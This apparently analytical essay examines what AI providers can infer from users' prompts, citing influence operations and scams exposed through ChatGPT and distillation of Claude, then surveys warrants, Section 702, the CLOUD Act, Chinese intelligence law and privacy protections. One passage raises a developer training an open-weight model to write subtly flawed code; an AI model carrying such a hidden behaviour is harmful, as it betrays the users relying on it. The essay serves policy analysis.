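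Peter Kyle's ChatGPT account contained more than the seven questions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had earlier refused a request for the whole history on grounds of cost. According to its *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), a full export also includes attachments and a metadata file, and Kyle's contained personal chats as well as official ones. The department estimated that extracting the official material would exceed the legal limit of 24 hours' work, though a language model could probably do most of that sorting in minutes.

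The government said that ChatGPT didn't replace the advice Kyle got from officials, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that none of its other ministers had used it for official work. The records therefore show very light use and are a poor guide to what a ministry would disclose to an AI provider if its staff drafted papers with AI and ran agents all day.

### A Chinese influence program seen from one account

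OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT account that the company banned and linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". These reports disclosed covert campaigns against foreign politicians and critics of the Chinese Communist Party.

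In mid-October 2025 the user also asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. Under the plan, operators would spread negative comments about her, pose as foreign residents to send Japanese politicians complaints from fake email accounts, exploit discontent over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, stir up anger at American tariffs, and post good news about Inner Mongolia.

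ChatGPT refused to help, but OpenAI had already received the plan. At the end of October the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The report followed the first five parts of the plan and left out Inner Mongolia, so the operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

Other status reports described a much larger program. According to one, 300 operators worked on it in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere in China. At various times the user referred to more than 100 tactics. Many were simple, such as flooding critics' conversations with irrelevant posts or filing false complaints to get their accounts suspended. A few went well beyond the internet. The user described operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. The user also quoted a security official who said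 operators had forged papers from an American county court to try to get a social media platform to remove content.

OpenAI searched the internet for traces of these activities. The Takaichi report named a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont". Investigators found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right ties and about American tariffs. Many of the accounts were days old. Another prompt described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". OpenAI had linked a site with exactly those words in its logo to a Chinese influence campaign in 2024. A third prompt described a hoax about the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, with a fake obituary and photos of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on such a hoax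 in 2023.

The hoax is the weaker match, because anyone who had read the Voice of America story could have described it. In the Takaichi case, the user wrote down the far-right and tariff themes before the posts appeared, so the user almost certainly had inside knowledge of that operation.

However, public posts can't confirm the size of the staff. The figure of 300 operators and many of the tactics come from the user's own statements, and OpenAI says it can't prove or disprove all of them. People who write status reports for their superiors have reason to exaggerate, but someone inventing results would probably have made them more flattering than some of the numbers in these reports. The user wrote that platforms removed almost 200 of the Takaichi operation's accounts within days, and that of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 (less than 0.3 percent) had received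 over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI mostly paraphrases the prompts instead of publishing them, so outsiders also have to trust its interpretation.

The program's own AI was mainly Chinese. The user described teams that used AI to monitor social media, profile people, translate and write, mostly with open-weight models on their own machines. One monthly report named the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and the image-recognition model YOLOv8. OpenAI couldn't see that work, but it learned about the program because one person wanted help wording reports that summarized the supposed work of hundreds of colleagues. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told reporters that the operation "revealed a lot about China's strategy", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*.

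Russian operators later revealed their activities in much the same way. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a covert campaign in Latin America that included a fake research center (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). According to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material with it. Their activity exposed campaigns that had not been publicly linked to Russia before, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI thinks the center's local employees didn't know they were working for Russians, which would mean that OpenAI knew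 more about their employer than they did.

### Questions and drafts

A question shows what someone doesn't know, and often what they intend to do. A Chinese hacking group asked Gemini, Google's model, for information on specific people in Pakistan, and Google found similar targets in the group's campaign, according to The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding*. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that another group used Gemini to look for victims' email addresses and account details, the first step of a phishing campaign whose targets included Ukraine. Phishing tricks people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. A provider that understood such questions in time could warn the victims before the attack.

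Governments ask revealing questions too. If finance ministry officials suddenly ask how other countries have limited bank withdrawals over a weekend, holders of that country's bonds would want to know. Search keywords could reveal the same interest, but a prompt is more likely to include why the official is asking and when they need an answer.

Drafts contain positions an organization hasn't yet settled on, and the instructions that come with a draft can explain its purpose. One user whom OpenAI traced to Russia generated an article arguing that the president of Angola should win the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the aim was to antagonize President Trump's team, which readers of the article could not have known. The same user sometimes pasted in a manager's edits and detailed comments in Russian, so OpenAI could see what the manager wanted changed.

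A series of drafts shows what an author added and what they gave up. In a company takeover, successive versions of an offer letter might show the price rising, and a margin comment might give the highest price the board has approved. A single draft is weaker evidence, because officials also write papers to try out an argument or to give a minister a bad option to reject. A provider that sees only one version may mistake it for the decision.

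### Code and documents

Someone who reads an organization's code can learn how its systems work, including parts the organization would never describe in public. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users in China who asked for code to log in to several social media platforms automatically and manage their interactions there. Another group asked for the design of a surveillance system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out warnings. OpenAI could tell from the request what the system was meant to do, but not whether anyone built it.

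The flaws in code may be more useful to a spy than its design. Suppose a bank asks a coding agent to repair a hole in its login page. Until the bank has installed the repair everywhere, anyone who reads the conversation knows how to break in. If the hole is in a shared software library, they may also be able to break into every other company that uses it. The bank has to describe the flaw precisely to get it fixed, so it can't easily hide it from the provider.

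Some hackers reveal their own tools to the provider. Google Cloud describes PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program that uses Gemini to rewrite its own source code in a disguised form. To do this, the program presumably has to send Google that code.

Internal documents are often easier to interpret than questions or code, because people write them to inform a colleague or persuade a superior. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. Other prompts outlined a campaign in Madagascar that included inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI therefore learned what services the network offered and what it expected them to cost.

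Criminals have been equally open about their finances. The operators of a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia used ChatGPT to analyze their accounts and write daily reports on their victims. One user in the network asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The reports listed each victim's status, the staff assigned and the "kill" value, which was the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final payment. OpenAI estimated from these inputs that the business was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, although it couldn't verify either number.

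Documents also contain other people's secrets. A law firm's files describe its clients' disputes, and a foreign ministry's files include papers from allied governments. If a state bans a foreign AI model from its own offices, its documents can still reach the provider through a supplier or an ally that uses the model.

### Agents and usage totals

An organization that gives an agent a whole task sends the provider the steps in order, including mistakes and corrections. No provider appears to have published an analysis of a foreign government's agents, but the Cambodian scam shows what a provider can reconstruct from a much simpler automated system. The scammers connected a chatbot to OpenAI's models and told it to pose as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked each man who clicked on an advertisement what kind of relationship he wanted and then sent him to the messaging app Telegram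 with a promotional code. There, staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI could follow the process from the advertisement to the last payment demand and knew the names of the departments responsible for each stage.

Agents' records would also contain information that finished documents leave out. If a drug company has an agent test 40 ways of making a compound and 39 fail, the company may patent the one that works and never mention the others. The agent's record contains all 40, and a competitor that read it could avoid months of wasted experiments.

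Usage totals can be informative even if nobody reads the prompts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says the three companies collected over 16 million exchanges, more than 13 million of them for MiniMax.

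Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. It used request metadata and technical clues to identify who was responsible, and compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, so Anthropic could see a competitor change its plans from one day to the next. In DeepSeek's case, metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, so it had reasons to publicize the campaigns and present them as alarming. But providers routinely have the kind of evidence it describes.

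Governments' usage could be informative in the same way. A defense ministry that suddenly doubles its use of AI on a Saturday night may be dealing with a crisis. Agents make such signals much harder to interpret. Suppose a ministry normally sends 10,000 prompts a day and one day sends 15,000. If each instruction to an agent sets off 200 prompts, 25 extra instructions would account for the whole increase, and one programmer could give that many in an afternoon. A provider would need to know which staff and software produced the increase before concluding anything about the ministry.

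### A hypothetical trade negotiation

Suppose country A wants to sell more beef to country B, and the two governments are negotiating how many tons B will admit duty-free each year. In return, A would open its insurance market to B's companies. A's trade ministry has calculated that this concession is worth making only if B admits at least 40,000 tons. B's government would accept up to 80,000 tons but hasn't told anyone.

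Suppose country A's officials prepare for trade talks with country B using an AI model whose records B can read. An economist uploads a spreadsheet that estimates what farmers would gain from quotas of different sizes. A colleague asks the model to shorten a cabinet paper that advises the minister to reject any quota below 40,000 tons. An AI agent collects the notes from earlier rounds of talks. B could estimate A's minimum from the spreadsheet and find the exact number in the cabinet paper.

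If neither side knew the other's limit and they were equally good at bargaining, they might settle halfway, at 60,000 tons. B now opens at 30,000, appears to give ground reluctantly, and stops at 41,000. At a duty of $1,000 a ton, the 19,000-ton difference costs A's exporters $19 million a year, or $190 million over a ten-year agreement. A's ministry got more than its minimum, so it would have no obvious reason to suspect anything.

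The records would be less useful to B if it already had a good idea of A's position from public statistics. If B's experts could have negotiated the quota down to 50,000 tons without the cabinet paper, the paper would lower it by only another 9,000. The records could also hurt B if they were out of date. A's cabinet might raise its minimum to 50,000 tons in a meeting where nobody uses AI. If B relied on the old paper and refused to go above 41,000, the talks would collapse even though both governments would have accepted anything between 50,000 and 80,000.

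The example works so well for B partly because a negotiation centers on a number. Many secrets can't be summed up so briefly. Someone reading a ministry's prompts about its relations with a neighboring country would find hundreds of opinions from officials who disagree with one another, and might predict the minister's decision no better than those officials could.

### What the provider doesn't see

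The most sensitive work may never reach the provider. Since late 2024 the US government has been able to use Claude on a platform run by the data analysis company Palantir and cleared for information up to "secret", according to Scientific American. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon has deployed them. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive said the company can't access military users' prompts. Anthropic was defending itself against the charge that it could interfere with military operations, so it had a motive to stress how little it can see or do. The claim is plausible, though, because a copy of a model can run on machines that its developer doesn't operate.

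The provider therefore sees a biased sample. It might receive a defense ministry's speeches and travel plans but none of its war plans, and it may not be able to tell that anything is missing. If officials stop asking about a subject, they may have lost interest or moved the work to a closed network because it became important.

Users also divide their work among several models. The user who wrote about Angola asked ChatGPT for prompts to give to Gemini, which apparently made some of the campaign's pictures. In the Chinese program, local models did much of the work, and OpenAI learned of it only from what the user mentioned. A provider without serious competitors would see more of each user's work, but it would still see little of what people do with open-weight models on their own machines.

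Sometimes the provider can't tell who the user is. The group that asked for a surveillance system used terms typical of people connected with China's public security system, but OpenAI couldn't establish which institution the group belonged to. Users can also deliberately make themselves harder to identify. According to Anthropic, one reseller of access to AI models ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant for copying Claude with those of unrelated customers.

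Providers can probably work out less than the published cases suggest. Companies have little reason to announce that they misread a user, and they can't announce what they failed to notice. Nearly all of these cases also concern spies, propagandists and criminals, whose activities leave public traces that investigators can look for. A provider would have fewer ways to check what it inferred from a finance ministry's prompts.

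### Plans, idle questions and planted prompts

Even a provider that understands a user's requests may not know whether the user intends to act on them. OpenAI banned a small group of accounts, probably in China, that drafted emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. The users claimed to represent a Hong Kong consulting firm and asked where US federal agencies have their offices and how to install face-swapping software for live video. Spies recruit people in much this way, but some of the requests also looked like ordinary business, and OpenAI couldn't determine whether the users ever sent the emails. It also couldn't find any activity in Africa that matched the Rybar proposals, which may have been unsuccessful sales pitches.

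A hypothetical calculation shows why it is difficult to infer intentions from queries. Suppose that 10,000 officials ask an AI model how to blockade a port, and only ten of them are preparing a real blockade. The others are designing exercises, studying history or worrying about a neighboring country. A screening system catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, about 500 people. Fewer than 2 percent of the people it flags are preparing a blockade.

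A provider that keeps long histories can distinguish plans from idle questions much better than one that sees only single prompts. If a flagged user later asks about fuel contracts for the same port, and a real planner is 50 times as likely to do so as anyone else, the chance that the user is preparing a blockade rises to about 47 percent. Similarly, in the Takaichi case, the plan on its own could have been one officer's proposal that went nowhere, but the status report two weeks later left little doubt. The 47 percent figure is only the chance that the plan is real, and armed forces prepare for many wars that their governments have no intention of starting.

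Users who expect surveillance can also plant false prompts. In the trade example, A's ministry could upload a fake cabinet paper that puts the minimum at 55,000 tons. If B believed it and stopped at 56,000 instead of 41,000, A's exporters would save an extra $15 million a year. The false minimum could not be above 80,000, or B would give up on the talks. Everyone in the ministry would also have to keep the real minimum out of every other prompt, because a single careless official could spoil the deception. The economist's spreadsheet would still point to 40,000.

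The agencies that read Crypto AG's traffic could usually trust it, because most customers thought their messages were safe and had no reason to put lies in them. A government that relies on a foreign company's AI knows the company may be able to read its prompts, so it can have an agent write thousands of plausible but false ones at little cost. The real prompts would still be in the provider's records, but analysts would need outside evidence to tell them from the false ones, much as OpenAI needed the hashtag.

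## How a government could obtain an AI provider's data

Police already use ordinary warrants to get conversations from AI companies, though in small numbers. An intelligence service that wants a foreign ministry's prompts could also use a secret order, hope the company volunteers them, steal them, or take control of the company.

### Warrants and subpoenas

Under OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests, an American agency can get a user's name, email address and payment details with a subpoena, which often doesn't require a judge. To get prompts, answers and files, the agency needs a warrant, which a judge should grant only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The agency must also identify the account and the period. OpenAI notifies the user before it discloses anything, except where the law forbids notice or in unusual cases such as emergencies. The digital rights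 group EFF finds Anthropic's commitment to requiring a warrant less precise.

Requests to OpenAI for content rose about elevenfold in 18 months. OpenAI's reports list 13 for the second half of 2024 and 75 for the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported no requests in the first half of 2025 and only a few in the second half.

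| Company and period | Content | Non-content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in 62 of the 75 cases. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly one account for every ten million users. Anthropic disclosed data in both of its content cases and in seven of the 20 others. It also received seven requests to preserve data, which stop a company from deleting a user's records while an agency applies for a warrant.

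Civil lawsuits can expose far more people's data. In December 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to give opposing lawyers in a copyright case 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026). Within three months the demand had grown to 108 million. OpenAI removed identifying details, but Lermen and colleagues showed that this may not keep the users anonymous.

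It isn't certain that the law itself requires a warrant for chatbot conversations. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires one for most content that communication and computing services store. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that this includes prompts and answers. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data that a browser exchanges with a website as electronic communications, even though a computer, not a person, answers. Lawyers on a panel summarized in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* mostly agreed that the act covers prompts and answers, but they thought a court might decide otherwise because the act's definitions are outdated.

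The government could then argue that users have no constitutional right to privacy in what they tell a company. The Supreme Court weakened this argument on June 29, 2026, when it held that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment if they demand a user's location history from Google. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the ruling casts serious doubt on applying the argument to digital information in general.

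Warrants are a poor tool for spying on a foreign government, because its negotiating plans are rarely evidence of an American crime. They are more useful against foreign companies. If a foreign bank used ChatGPT to draft memos about evading American sanctions, those memos would be the evidence a prosecutor needs. American law also lets prosecutors share foreign intelligence they find with the intelligence agencies.

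### The warrant for the author of two prompts

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, from September 2025, started from prompts rather than an account. Homeland Security investigators were looking for the administrator of several child abuse sites, whom they knew only by a username. The suspect told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared two prompts, both unrelated to the crime, with their answers. One was about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and the other produced a poem in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A."

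The warrant identified the account by these exchanges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The warrant ordered OpenAI to disclose the user's names, login details, internet addresses and session histories for April 2025. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, but investigators did not need it in the end. Heise online's *Precedent* reports that the suspect had also mentioned spending seven years in Germany and having a father who served in Afghanistan, and that such clues were enough to identify him.

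Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this warrant properly limited. Investigators already had evidence against one person and used the prompts to find that person's account. Two long and distinctive answers made a false match very unlikely. By contrast, a search for everyone who asked a certain question begins without a suspect, and most of the people it finds will be innocent. A warrant for everyone who searched for the address of a burned house might catch the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and a pizza courier.

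The two searches are technically almost the same, so a company that can find one account from a prompt can probably list every account that sent it. The law on such lists is unsettled. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that a warrant demanding data on everyone who was near a crime scene was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court didn't decide that question in its June ruling. As of May 2026, no federal court appeared to have issued a binding decision on warrants for every account that sent a chatbot a particular prompt.

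Providers can also limit what a government can obtain by changing what they store. Warrants for data on everyone near a crime scene once made up over a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States. Google then moved location histories onto users' devices and can no longer answer such warrants.

### Foreign-intelligence orders

Section 702 is better suited to spying on a foreign ministry, because it doesn't require a suspected crime or a separate warrant for each target. The law has lapsed, but its existing orders remain in force until March 2027. Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to obey them, but several parts of the definition in the U.S. Code's *§ 1881. Definitions* could cover an AI company.

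One part of the definition covers services that let users send or receive electronic communications. Another covers computer storage or processing for the public, which fits a chatbot fairly well. *The Stored Communications Act at 40* (Pervaiz, 2026) explains that Congress took both parts from the laws that govern warrants for stored messages. Investigators relied on the Stored Communications Act when they sought the ChatGPT warrant, which suggests that at least part of the government thinks OpenAI is covered. Pfefferkorn cautions that the agent may have copied the wording from an older application.

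The clause Congress added in 2024 is even broader. In a letter the Brennan Center published, civil liberties groups warned that the government could use it to compel almost any American business. But if the older definitions already apply to a public chatbot, the government would hardly need the clause.

A company can be a provider for one service and not for another. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the surveillance court examined each of the company's services separately in the 2022 case that the company won. An AI developer's public chat app is therefore easier for the government to reach under the statute than a private system the developer runs for a single customer, which may not count as a service to the public. The statute very probably covers the main public AI services, although no published court decision appears to have settled the question.

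Much less is known about whether the government has used this power on AI companies. American law lets companies report national security orders only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported receiving between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. These figures include orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and national security letters, which demand limited information about a user's identity. Anthropic reports after a one-year delay and gives ranges of 0 to 99 for 2024. OpenAI didn't mention such orders in its report for the second half of 2024, and it listed only ordinary requests in its summary for the first half of 2026.

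Since the ranges start at zero, they can't show that either company has ever received a Section 702 directive. The government had almost 350,000 Section 702 targets in 2025, so OpenAI's upper limit of 249 accounts would be about one for every 1,400 targets. OpenAI was therefore at most a minor source for the program at the end of 2025, unless its count leaves out accounts added under earlier directives. The agencies could also get prompts from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which run some of the same models and report separately.

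A directive covers only the accounts the government names, so an agency learns less from it than the provider could learn by analyzing all its users' conversations.

### Data stored abroad

OpenAI serves users in Switzerland and the European Economic Area through an Irish company. It generally tells agencies outside Ireland to ask for those users' data through the Irish authorities. Business customers can also choose to store their content in Europe. In either case, an American court may still be able to order disclosure of the data.

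In 2013 prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. The Supreme Court heard the case in 2018 but never had to decide it. *A Needle In A Legal Haystack* (Totenberg, 2018) recounts that Congress passed the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data) three weeks after the argument. The act requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

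Control of the data matters more than the location of the server. If engineers in California can retrieve a file from a data center in Frankfurt, their employer probably controls the file. If only an independent German company can retrieve it, the American firm may have nothing to hand over. A European subsidiary of an American provider is a harder case, because control depends on how the companies divide their powers and who can operate the system.

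The CLOUD Act doesn't remove the need for a warrant. A provider can ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, but the act's procedure for doing so covers only the laws of countries that have made an agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia. EU privacy law restricts transfers to foreign authorities without an international agreement, so a provider can face conflicting duties. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without France's consent. Carniaux said he couldn't, but that no such transfer had ever happened.

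The CLOUD Act's rule on foreign storage applies to orders under the Stored Communications Act. It is not publicly clear how far a Section 702 directive reaches data that a company keeps only abroad. *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (Irion, 2026) cites Executive Order 12333 as another source of the NSA's authority. The order lets the NSA intercept foreigners' communications outside the United States, but it doesn't give the agency the keys to encrypted traffic.

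Local storage helps against some demands. If a European company runs the service on its own, an American agency may need European cooperation to get the data, as it did after SWIFT moved its messages. But storing data in another country also gives that country's government a chance to demand it.

### China's intelligence law

Chinese law, as written, is broader. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all organizations and citizens to support intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep what they know about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request their help. People who obstruct the agencies can be detained for up to 15 days or face criminal charges. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a duty to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes. These duties apply to every company,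 including an AI company's cloud supplier, so an AI company can't escape them by arguing that it isn't a communications provider.

Legal experts disagree about how much the intelligence law can compel. In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, gave American regulators an opinion from two Chinese lawyers, who argued that the law doesn't authorize the government to make manufacturers plant back doors and that intelligence agencies must respect companies' lawful rights. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that such limits mean little if a company has no realistic way to enforce them against the state. Clarke has the stronger argument. Yahoo lost its case against the American government but could at least appeal, while no comparable challenge by a Chinese company is publicly known.

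DeepSeek has stated in its privacy policy that it stores users' data, including their prompts, in China. The Chinese authorities therefore don't need a law like the CLOUD Act to obtain that data. They could also pressure a Chinese company that stores data in Singapore, if its staff in China can retrieve the data or order others to do so.

The evidence that the Chinese state has read foreigners' prompts is weak. In June 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed senior American official as saying that DeepSeek shared user information with Beijing's surveillance network. The official may have had good intelligence, but the US government published none of it and was competing with China over AI. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' prompts, without their consent, to a company affiliated with ByteDance. This is firmer evidence, but it concerns a transfer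 between companies.

ByteDance has also admitted that employees improperly obtained the data of journalists who reported on TikTok. The employees were trying to find out who was leaking to the journalists. The episode shows that staff could obtain such data, although ByteDance said they had broken its rules, but it isn't evidence of state involvement.

The lack of proof is weak evidence about what happens in secret, because DeepSeek appears to publish no count of government requests and its staff would risk prosecution if they disclosed secret cooperation. Much of what the public knows about American access comes from court records, official reports and Snowden's leaks. A foreign ministry would be sensible to assume that Chinese agencies can obtain its prompts from DeepSeek, without assuming that they routinely do.

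### Disclosure without an order

The Stored Communications Act generally bars a covered provider from giving a user's content to the government without legal process. The exceptions include consent, emergencies and the protection of the provider's rights or property. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says it cooperated with police after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes.

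Companies can also report users to the police without being asked. Christakis examines an armed police call-out in Strasbourg and two mass shootings, and finds that the companies' error rates, number of reports and criteria for reporting users are almost entirely secret.

Of the disclosures that the companies count, reports of child abuse material are by far the most numerous. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and received 794 government requests of all kinds. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the center. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it but doesn't require them to look for it, so the number of reports depends partly on how hard each company looks.

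A provider can also give governments intelligence by publishing it. OpenAI described the Chinese plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi in a public report, so Japan could learn of it without a legal order. OpenAI was exposing an abuse of its service, but it also chose which operation to reveal and how much of the user's prompts to paraphrase. A provider that wanted to help its own government could be more selective about what it revealed.

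### Theft and insiders

A government with no authority over a provider can try to steal its data. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into email accounts and took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. Microsoft's contracts and privacy policies did not protect the emails, because the hackers could pass as legitimate users.

A government may find it easier to recruit an employee. American prosecutors say that in 2015 a Twitter engineer working for Saudi Arabia looked up the private details of more than 6,000 accounts. An AI company's staff could be more valuable recruits, because one employee with access to flagged conversations might see the plans of several governments. Limits on access and tamper-proof logs make this harder, though the logs help only if someone checks them.

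A government may not need to break into a provider's systems if the provider leaves data exposed. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could access, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories. Any intelligence service that found the database before Wiz did could have copied it.

A government may secretly take data from a company even when it can legally compel the company to hand data over. Documents that Snowden leaked described how the NSA and its British counterpart copied traffic from the private links between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's, although both companies already supplied data through PRISM. Tapping a link collects whatever passes through it, including data from accounts that an order would not cover.

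### Ownership and direction

A government can influence a private AI company without owning it. According to Lawfare, an official said that the Trump administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay its Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic declined. *The Mythos Recall and the Global AI Sovereignty Debate* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied with the order, though it had been able to refuse the earlier request.

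Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). OpenAI also told the government who the partners were. Both episodes mainly concerned the chokepoint effect, but the list of partners also gave the government a little intelligence, because it showed which organizations would get the new models first. Neither episode is evidence that the government asked for prompts.

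Foreigners can't count on AI companies to resist on their behalf. In its dispute with the Pentagon earlier in 2026, Anthropic objected to the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans but, as Irion points out, not of people in other countries. That dispute was about using AI to analyze data, not handing over customers' prompts, but foreign users would have reason to worry that a secret agreement on access might make a similar distinction.

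In 2021 a fund backed by China's government bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it one of three seats on the board. A director can influence company policy and learn about the business, but the seat doesn't by itself give the state access to the servers.

A government that fully owned and ran an AI service would receive users' prompts directly, whereas the owners of Crypto AG still had to intercept their customers' messages. Unless its own laws prevented it, the government could search every user's conversations by topic instead of naming accounts. There would be no separate company to challenge these searches in court or publish how many were made.

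## Ways to keep queries from the provider, and their limits

Users who don't trust a provider, or the government behind it, have five main ways to try to keep either from getting a readable copy of their prompts.

| Protection | Whom it stops | What users must still trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The staff of a provider that keeps its word | The provider, its security and the courts that can override it | Some features or models may be unavailable |
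| Removing sensitive details | Readers who can't guess what is missing | Their own judgment of what a reader could work out | Staff time and worse answers |
| Open-weight model on their own machines | The AI company and anyone who could compel or hack it | Their own machines and staff | Hardware and a weaker model |
| Confidential computing (processing in protected hardware) | The provider's staff, and hackers who take over its ordinary software | The chipmaker, the published code and whoever controls the building | Special hardware and repeated code audits |
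| Computing on encrypted data | Everyone who lacks the user's key | The encryption and their own devices | Very low speed, and so far only small models |

### Contracts and edited prompts

A zero-retention contract limits what a court or a hacker can find later, but customers can rarely tell whether the provider is following it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore tested AI providers by putting fake secrets into prompts and watching for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many providers, disconnected three of them. This method can detect someone who tries a stolen password, but not an intelligence service that reads a cabinet paper and keeps quiet about it.

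Users can also remove sensitive parts from a prompt before sending it, and software can help them remove names and addresses. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* describes a filter that can tell a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details. But a ministry's secrets are often plans and numbers, which the model may need for the task.

In the trade example, A's officials could call the countries X and Y and multiply every tonnage by a secret factor of 1.7, which turns the minimum of 40,000 tons into 68,000. The model could still shorten the paper. But if the paper also gives last year's exports as 34,000 tons and public customs statistics show 20,000, anyone who recognizes the negotiation can work out the factor and recover the real minimum. Disguising more of the paper would make this harder, but the model can't take beef prices into account if the disguise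 hides that the paper is about beef.

### Open-weight models on the user's own machines

An organization that runs an open-weight model on its own machines sends no prompts to an AI company, so a court order to the company, a spy among its staff or a break-in at its data center would reveal nothing about how the organization uses the model.

An organization that runs a model on its own machines still has to protect them, and a small ministry may be worse at this than a large AI company. The organization also depends on the model's developer, who could in principle train the model to write subtly flawed code, much as Crypto AG's owners weakened machines for export. But if the machines have no outside connection, the model can't send the prompts to anyone.

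The main drawback of using open-weight models is lower quality, but the gap is currently small. The best ones are some months behind the best closed models. This hardly matters for editing papers or summarizing meetings, but it matters more when two sides are racing to find the same software flaw.

Local models would protect users much less well against a dominant provider, whose own models would by definition be far better. If the provider's lead grew to several years, a ministry would have to choose between keeping its secrets and using the best model. It would be most tempted to use the provider's model for its hardest problems, which are often the most sensitive.

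A local model also protects only the work people do on it. The Chinese influence operators ran much of their AI locally, but OpenAI still learned about their program because one user asked its model for help with reports.

A developer could let customers run its closed model on their own machines, but the customers might copy it. Anthropic and the security firm Irregular proposed confidential computing for this problem in a joint paper. They wanted the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the company that runs the machines to be able to work together without trusting one another.

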